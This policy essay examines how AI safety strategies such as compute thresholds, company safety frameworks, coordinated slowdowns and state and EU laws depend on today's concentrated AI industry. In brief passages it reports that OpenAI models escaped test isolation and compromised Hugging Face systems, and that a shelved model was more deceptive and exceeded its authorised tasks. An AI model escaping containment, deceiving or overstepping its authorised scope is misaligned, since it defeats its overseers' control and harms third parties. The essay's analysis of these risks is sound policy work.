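# How AI safety strategies depend on today's geopolitics and industry

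## The conditions that safety strategies rely on and how to test for them

An AI safety strategy is a plan for reducing large-scale harm from AI. Some strategies are technical, such as research on monitoring what a model does. Others are company policies, laws, export controls or treaties. Most of the prominent strategies emerged while a handful of companies, nearly all American, built the most capable models. How well they work depends, to differing degrees, on that arrangement lasting.

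One example is the proposal that governments should monitor the world's largest computing clusters. Developers train a model on thousands of specialised chips, and the total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. The most capable models have needed so much training compute that only a few data centres could produce one. Inspectors can therefore detect a dangerous model before it is finished by monitoring those data centres and no one else. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) finds the same reasoning behind the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which set its threshold at 10^26 operations. This reasoning holds only as long as nobody can train a dangerous model with less compute than the monitored data centres or thresholds are meant to catch.

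A threshold of 10^26 operations no longer separates frontier AI models from the rest. On December 4, 2026, the chief science officer of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Within a day, a user of the forum LessWrong called this bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). One such proposal, known as Plan A, would have let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user replied that the disclosure covers only most of the year's models and that the largest may well have used more, but the threshold would still miss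 the smaller models that advanced the frontier.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the US company Nvidia. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would need roughly 32,000 H100-equivalents for ninety days.

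### Four conditions

Cheap training threatens one assumption of one strategy. Across the field as a whole, four broader conditions recur.

Few organisations are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Three or four companies can meet, agree on a limit and watch one another, and a regulator can identify them all. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. In The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, put the American lead over China in AI at about six months.

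The United States dominates AI chips. A government can count chips and refuse to sell them, which it cannot do with an idea, so American control of the supply gives Washington a lever over who trains what. In May 2025 the US had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, by Segal's figures, and China 15 percent. (GPUs are the chips that train and run models. The figure describes who has computing power, which is only indirect evidence of who can make the chips.)

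Some safety strategies rely on governments cooperating with their own companies or with each other, and either relationship can fail while the other holds. Voluntary testing requires a company to trust officials with an unreleased model. Segal sees no stable balance between the state and companies after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while its Claude model was supporting US operations in Iran. Any treaty requires cooperation among states. According to Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, the two countries could not yet agree on AI's most serious risks in September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) was still calling for the subject to be put at the top of the two leaders' agenda.

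One condition is that research is openly published. Outside scientists can check a safety claim, or repeat a method on another model, only if developers release enough detail. They now release rather little. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, in response to a similar release by OpenAI, and remarked that labs rarely share such data. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs.

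### Three changes

Three developments would upset these conditions, and each has already begun somewhere.

Multipolarity means that so many developers or states are near the frontier that no one or two of them can bind the rest. Some governments are working towards it. Segal reports that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all hope to build an advantage in some part of the supply chain, but he doubts that they can catch up if training keeps requiring huge amounts of energy and capital. Multipolarity could also come from companies, if followers learn to copy the leaders cheaply.

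Nationalization is government control of AI developers. It ranges from full nationalization, where a state owns the developers, to soft nationalization, where it steers them through directives, contracts and rules about who may use a model, without changing who owns them.

Open-weight proliferation is the spread of capable models that anyone can download. Weights are the numerical parameters set during a model's training, and whoever has them can run the model. Kembery follows the researcher Elizabeth Seger and colleagues in calling a model open-weight when at least its architecture and trained weights are public. Users can then modify the model on their own machines, including by training away its safeguards. A company can quickly shut off access to a model that it offers only through its own servers, but it has no way to recall weights it has released.

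The effects of the three changes can't simply be added together, because nationalization can strengthen the first condition while destroying the fourth. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Sullivan and the former government AI engineer Tal Feldman, describes how this could happen. If superintelligence were within reach and hard to copy, and China were racing for it, Washington might mount a second Manhattan Project. It would have to choose between a single organisation and several competing laboratories, but the project would operate in something like military secrecy either way. A treaty negotiator might welcome having one developer per country to deal with, but outside safety researchers would lose nearly everything they could study.

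Sullivan and Feldman see little security value in a single national champion if rivals copy breakthroughs quickly, since those rivals would soon have whatever it built. But state control and open weights can also occur together. Kembery cites Saudi Arabia's Allam and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon, state-led models with public weights. A government that trails the frontier may have good reason to release its models' weights.

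### Assumption-based planning

Planners outside AI have long had to consider how changing conditions would affect their plans. Around the end of the Cold War, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, developed a procedure for this in work for the US Army. Planning for a single most likely future had suited a stable rivalry with the Soviet Union, but it made much less sense once that rivalry ended. In their procedure, planners start with a finished plan and identify the assumptions behind it.

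*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans. An assumption is important if its negation would force significant changes in those plans. Dewar's later book of the same title calls important assumptions "load-bearing". An assumption can lead to heavy spending and still fail this test. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and spent heavily on preparing to, but this assumption failed because Army doctrine would have stayed the same had it fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective passed.

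Next the planners ask which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could break them before the end of the planning period. They have to fix the period in advance, because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough time. For each vulnerable assumption, they look for signposts, shaping actions and hedges. A signpost is an event or measurement that clearly shows the assumption weakening. A shaping action helps keep the assumption true, and a hedge prepares for its failure. In Dewar's illustration, taking an unreliable car to the mechanic before a dinner date is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's car is a hedge.

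In a hypothetical strategy, the three companies that lead the field agree that whenever one of them trains a model able to find serious flaws in common software, it will hold the model back for ninety days and use it to help software makers repair those flaws. The planning period is two years.

The agreement assumes, among other things, that repairs take no more than ninety days and that no outsider will have an equally capable model during the delay. If repairs take 110 days, the companies can lengthen the delay and keep the plan. If a fourth developer releases an equivalent model on day ten, the delay protects nobody. The absence of a close rival is therefore essential to the plan. That assumption is also vulnerable. Suppose the fourth developer trailed by fourteen months a year ago and trails by eight now. At that pace, in ten months its lag will fall below three months and the agreement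 will stop working.

A reasonable signpost is the day when the lag, on a test that all sides accept, drops below six months. On the same trend, that will happen four months from now, leaving six months of warning. Inviting the fourth developer to join is a shaping action, and if the talks would take three months, they can wait for the signpost. The hedge is a system that drafts and tests repairs automatically, cutting the time software makers need from ninety days to ten. If the system takes a year to build, six months of warning is too little, and work has to start now. Even then, it would be finished two months late, which is a reason to open the talks early too.

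Dewar and colleagues state the general form of this timing rule. An action can wait if there will be enough warning to complete it, or if the organisation can carry it out quickly after the assumption has failed. Otherwise it belongs in the current plan. They add that a hedge can undermine a shaping action. For example, someone facing a wild animal should stand firm, since backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. The invented agreement has the same problem, because building the repair system means giving hundreds of software firms early access to the model, and each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal the weights and pass them to the fourth developer.

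Each of the three changes would damage this agreement differently. Multipolarity would add developers who never signed it. A government that controls one of the signatories may prefer to keep the flaws for its intelligence services to use. An open-weight release of a comparable model would end the delay for everyone on the day of the release.

Combinations of failures are harder to test. If assumptions can fail in M ways, there are 2^M − 1 combinations of one or more failures, so three ways give seven cases and ten give 1,023. Dewar and colleagues recommend testing failures one at a time, except where a particular combination clearly has effects of its own. Nationalization together with open-weight proliferation is such an exception, since each changes how likely the other is and what it would do.

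The evidence for the method is mostly anecdotes from the people who devised it. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and they offer its adoption by Army planners as the measure of success. Their best illustration comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Shell's planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union selling cheap gas to Europe, and listed politicians who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. They also cut the platform's cost and declined to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, Shell bought reserves at half what they had cost six months before. A less successful case is a manufacturer whose plans, in late 2000, assumed that the economic boom would continue. Dewar's team pointed out this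 assumption, but the market turned before the firm had worked through the alternatives.

### Earlier audits of AI strategy

Others have looked for hidden assumptions in AI policy, usually one at a time. Kembery questions what he calls the "Big Compute" paradigm, the belief that dangerous capability comes from huge, expensive and visible training runs. If this is true, regulators have few companies to supervise, because few can afford such runs. Regulators can also use the size of a planned run as an early indication of what the model will be able to do, and they can count and withhold chips, because chips are physical objects.

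Kembery lists five developments that could undermine this: smaller models, models that regulators don't know about, techniques that draw new abilities out of existing models, training spread over scattered computers, and open weights. The evidence for them was uneven in 2024. Scattered computing hardly mattered. Akash, a marketplace for spare computing power, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. The evidence on smaller models was much stronger. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. On the central figure, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today would require 10^25 after 28 months, and it would fall below a fixed threshold well before then.

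The Anthropic disclosure supports this part of the argument but does less to undermine the rest. The efficient models came from a company with very large clusters, and Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A threshold on single training runs can fail even while a chip shortage still keeps newcomers out. Strategies that use compute to identify dangerous models are therefore more vulnerable than strategies that use it to limit who can compete.

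Mengesha (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that existing policies concentrate on preventing harm, through tests before release and limits on use, and offer little if prevention fails. He calls this a "robustness gap". Policymakers who forecast before acting either cannot agree on a forecast and do nothing, or agree on one that turns out wrong. He prefers Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test a candidate policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails.

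He attributes the gap to economic incentives. Everyone benefits from preparedness, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. Companies also gain from staying vague, because a published trigger for action limits their room to bargain with regulators and rivals. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and agencies would file in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. The incentive argument is persuasive, and it applies to hedges as much as to emergency plans. It does not identify which assumption's failure would most damage a given strategy.

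Sullivan and Feldman come closest to a full audit of these conditions. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman sketch a US policy for each. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* collects forecasts for 2035 that foreign policy experts made in July 2026, using a simpler grid of four worlds.

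The merits of a policy can vary widely across the eight worlds. In the race for a superintelligence that is hard to copy, export controls on chips should be as tight as enforcement allows. Where AI levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, the same controls help less and might even hurt by slowing the spread of American systems abroad. Still, the essay is a guide to national advantage, with safety as one aim among several. It presents nationalization as a policy that Washington might choose, whereas a company or research group has to treat it as a risk outside its control.

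### The cost of preparing for everything

One objection to preparing for every possible future is that money and skilled people are scarce, so a strategy spread that widely may achieve little in the likeliest one. An organisation that could secure a good agreement among three companies might instead spend its year preparing for an industry of thirty companies, a state takeover and the wide release of free models, and end up with no agreement.

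Sullivan and Feldman reply that planners should begin with a base case, the world they think most likely, and fit the strategy to it. Planners would then hedge by looking for policies that work in several worlds, preferring reversible ones, and identifying any that would do harm if the base case proved wrong. Sullivan and Feldman also want plans for the most dangerous worlds, including unlikely ones.

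Dewar and colleagues once applied their method to a list of everything the Army would modernise if money were no object. They found almost nothing to test, because the list covered nearly any future. The planners' beliefs about the world became clear only after budget cuts forced them to choose. On this view, it is normal for a strategy to have load-bearing assumptions, and the aim is to identify them and take a few well-timed precautions.

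The reply is sound as long as the precautions require few resources compared with the strategy itself, but sometimes they require many. A government can't use a modest hedge to reconcile the tightest possible chip controls with a campaign to spread American systems around the world, so it has to favor one. It can still decide beforehand which evidence would make it change course, and assign someone to look for it.

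## Company safety frameworks and agreed slowdowns

The leading AI companies write many of the safety rules they follow. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic has had one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework, but the companies still choose most of its contents.

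A company's safety framework binds only that company, so it protects the public less as more developers reach the frontier. Having more developers also makes an agreed slowdown harder to arrange.

### From threshold to release

Under a safety framework, a company sets a threshold, which is a capability that would make a model dangerous. It then tests its models for that capability. If a model has crossed the threshold, or might have, the company has to strengthen its safeguards. Senior staff then decide whether to release the model.

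The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to block dangerous requests with filters, pay outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protect the weights from theft. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

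OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha credits all three companies with clear internal triggers, but notes that the companies treat each hazard separately. No trigger covers a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself further.

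On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity, and it began monitoring all use of the model with software tools. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, given the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

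Testing is the weakest step. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). A company under commercial pressure is poorly placed to make such judgments about its own product, but nobody else currently has the authority to make them.

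### When a rival has no safeguards

Anthropic's written framework used to be stricter. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

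Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that ["we cannot commit to following them unilaterally"]. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its influence.

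Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make the same argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions or wait until it can.

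If a rival is instead three months behind and publishes nothing about its safeguards, Anthropic can't show that it has a clear lead or that the rival is safe, so neither promise applies. The company is still free to pause and writes that it would strongly consider doing so. But both promises require evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive newcomer can keep them from applying. Multipolarity would therefore weaken the framework even if its text stayed the same.

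If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's models to be high, and justifies releasing its own model partly by the risk that other developers already pose, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it did to press for regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve.

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safety requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI must first confirm that another developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise the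 framework. Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Mengesha grants that conditional rules of this kind are transparent, but objects that they relax a commitment without reducing the harm. The importance of this objection depends on the danger. For example, someone seeking help with a weapon will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so once a careless developer has released a capable model with weak safeguards, other developers' strict safeguards prevent little.

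Each developer adds a separate chance of an accident with its own model, so a company can lower the total risk even if its rivals do nothing, and their carelessness would not excuse its own accidents. If five developers each run an independent 2 percent risk of losing control of a model, the chance of at least one such accident is 9.6 percent. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to 8.7 percent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a real case in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a security test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

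### Why the number of developers matters

If each frontier developer holds back a dangerous model with probability 0.9, whatever the others do, the chance that all *n* of them hold back is 0.9^*n*. That is 0.73 for three developers, 0.35 for ten, and 0.12 for twenty. To give twenty developers the same chance as three, each would have to hold back with probability 0.984. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise warns that proliferation makes a coordinated pause harder by increasing the number of actors who can do frontier work.

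The developers face the same laws, read about the same accidents and copy one another, so the calculation's assumption that they decide independently is wrong. For example, a strict law might have an even chance of passing. If it passes, each developer holds back with probability 0.99, and if it fails, with probability 0.81. Each developer's average probability of holding back is still 0.9, but the probability that they all hold back changes.

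| Developers | Independent decisions | Law with an even chance of passing | Range possible with any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0 to 0.90 |

The chance of restraint is at the top of the range when all developers give way on the same occasions, such as the repeal of a law. It is at the bottom when they give way on different occasions, because their individual risks then add up. Treating their decisions as independent is a harmless simplification with three developers, but with ten or more, the chance of restraint depends almost entirely on how those decisions are linked. The law in the example more than triples that chance for twenty developers, but if the law fails to pass, the chance is under 2 percent.

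Imitation between companies has strengthened safety precautions as well as weakened them. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would match a commitment by Anthropic on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that by mid-November the company had begun assessments by four outside organisations, including the evaluation group METR. Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it need not delay a model in the meantime.

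All three companies loosened their commitments between February 2025 and February 2026 by adding clauses about careless rivals. They may have copied one another or responded to the same competition.

One company's restraint can also increase another's reward for going ahead, because the customers of companies that pause become available to those that continue. A clause that relaxes safeguards after a rival's release makes it more likely that one failure to hold back will lead to several. It doesn't change the chance that every company holds back, since it applies only after one has failed to. With ten independent developers, the chance of at least one failure is already 65 percent.

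AI developers may fail to cooperate even if they all want to. Mengesha points to experiments based on climate change, in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know where the danger point is, contributions collapse because each expects the others to contribute less. The experiments didn't study AI companies, but AI companies also disagree about where the danger begins.

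### The slowdowns of 2026

By the summer of 2026, many employees of the leading companies wanted a way to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 of them, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. The statement described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

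Their employers soon followed. On September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that preventing harm now required slower progress in capabilities as well as more safety work. He added that progress would still seem fast. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Altman and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, responded favourably. By September 15, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

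A handful of executives publicly declared their support for a slowdown within a few days. Twenty developers could hardly have moved so fast, and some would have had good reason to refuse. Karpf complains that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown can preserve a leader's position, which is one reason companies further back may not join. Endorsing a slowdown is also easier than defining one. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposals of five developers in November and found plenty of variety but no clear rules.

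In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was the clearest act of restraint that autumn, and it required no agreement. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

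OpenAI needed no treaty, waiver or promise from anyone else to delay the release, but the delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, at most about six weeks after the release date OpenAI had planned for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would hold a model for a year while several rivals sold equivalent models.

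Anthropic's November announcement concerned a different kind of threshold, based on how fast AI improves. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and when automated research plausibly accounts for much of the change. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective scale grows ninefold, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). In July Anthropic said that AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes does not meet the test.

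On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speedup.

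Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. A promise to delay would still depend on Anthropic having a clear lead or good evidence about its competitors. A lead would be hard to demonstrate, since Lehane had already described early signs that AI was speeding up research at OpenAI. Outsiders can't easily check the judgment either. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That argument for secrecy becomes stronger as more rivals are able to learn from such evidence.

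### Antitrust law

A company is free to delay its own product, but competitors who agree to delay theirs may be breaking antitrust law, which treats an agreement to restrict supply much like an agreement to raise prices. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another structure for the talks. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a more limited idea, a July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff to exempt AI companies that share information about threats. The bill would help companies warn one another of an attack, but an agreement to train more slowly would presumably need separate permission.

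On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The allegation doesn't establish that the law forbids such statements, but companies now have to consider the legal risk before praising a rival's restraint.

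*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, includes antitrust experts' answers to the Chamber's question about an antitrust exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help the companies predict what officials will challenge, but it generally wouldn't stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September case. An agreed slowdown therefore depends on a government willing to do more than leave it unchallenged.

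An agreement is easier to reach among a few developers, but a court has more reason to worry about it when those developers dominate the market. Companies can reduce the legal risk by publishing separate commitments that take effect when certain facts about competitors become public. Anthropic's two promises to delay have roughly this form. Such commitments don't require companies to meet or bargain, but they depend on good evidence about what competitors are doing, which secretive companies won't supply.

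### A developer without a framework

If a new developer reached the frontier with no safety framework and no interest in adopting one, a joint slowdown among the other companies would probably be the first measure to fail. Those companies would be giving up sales and influence without preventing the capability from spreading, and clauses in their own frameworks would let them reconsider. Their safeguards against misuse would still protect their own products but would protect the public less, because a determined attacker could use the newcomer's model instead.

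Other parts of a framework would remain in place. Anthropic has promised to publish its Risk Reports, keep its existing filters and monitor its internal AI development whatever its competitors do. OpenAI's monitoring of training runs would continue to reduce the chance of another escape from a test. If the companies kept publishing their results, they could also use them to tell governments what the newcomer's model can probably do.

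Minimum legal requirements would help most, because they apply to every developer within the law's reach at the same time. The companies have asked for some of these requirements. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks that include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Lehane wants national requirements that apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems. Exempting startups is fair to small companies, but the rules must cover a newcomer as soon as its models become dangerous, even if it is still small. American law would also do little about a Chinese developer a few months behind.

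Companies can also make more promises that don't depend on rivals. The best ones guard against a company's own model, because they reduce risk even when nobody else follows. OpenAI could commit to holding back any model that fails its alignment tests, as it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, even if a competitor releases one. To make such promises harder to drop, Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act once their declared trigger was met. Companies would have to post the bonds before the competition arrived, because afterwards they would have much less reason to agree.

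## Laws that apply above a compute or revenue threshold

Unlike a company policy, a law can bind a developer that never agreed to it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws for developers of the most capable models. California, New York and the EU identify these developers mainly by training compute, and the American laws also use annual revenue. A developer below the thresholds usually has few or no duties, even if its model is dangerous.

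### Who has to comply

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

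Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including details such as the model's intended uses. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The risks covered are those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

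SB 53 sets no safety standard that models must meet. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials the means to check them, and credits the law with inspiring laws in New York and Illinois. The three state laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

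New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers with over $500 million in revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

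The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

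The laws also differ in geographic reach. SB 53 has no place-of-business test, so its definitions include a developer in Beijing as well as one in San Francisco. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The AI Act covers any provider that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

### Federal preemption

A federal law could override all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not replaced them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has a litigation task force that targets California's AI laws, among others. The task force can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it can't repeal one itself.

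OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress adopt the common core of the three laws, strengthen it, and preempt state rules on the same risks. Developers would have one set of duties instead of several, but a badly chosen threshold would apply nationwide, and no state could correct it.

### Why legislators chose compute

A developer needs to know before it starts training whether the law will apply. It can't test the model yet, but it knows roughly how much compute the training will take. SB 53 lists three qualities of a good definition, which are that developers can apply it early, that it is simple, and that outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets the first two better than most measures. Kembery quotes Sastry and colleagues, who called compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" in an influential 2024 paper. Models trained with more compute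 have also tended to be more capable.

That relationship changes as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/6^*t* after *t* years. Kembery used an older estimate, in which the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7-fold a year.

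| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold yearly gain | Operations needed, 2.7-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^24 |

On the faster estimate, a capability that today takes just over California's compute threshold to train will take less than the EU's in a little over fifteen months. Both estimates are averages, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower.

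SB 53 partly anticipates this in its findings, which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. But the problem has also reached the frontier, since most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Kaplan disclosed, and many took considerably fewer. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so on these numbers most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not be frontier models under California law.

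Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. One commenter who replied to backslashN had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks that several took less than a third of that. If well-informed outsiders can be this wrong, compute does poorly on the third quality in SB 53's list. A regulator would need the developer's own records to know which models the law covers.

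### One large model and several small ones

SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the compute threshold, so Anthropic is covered even if most of its models are below it. Most of the law's duties, though, apply only to the models above the threshold.

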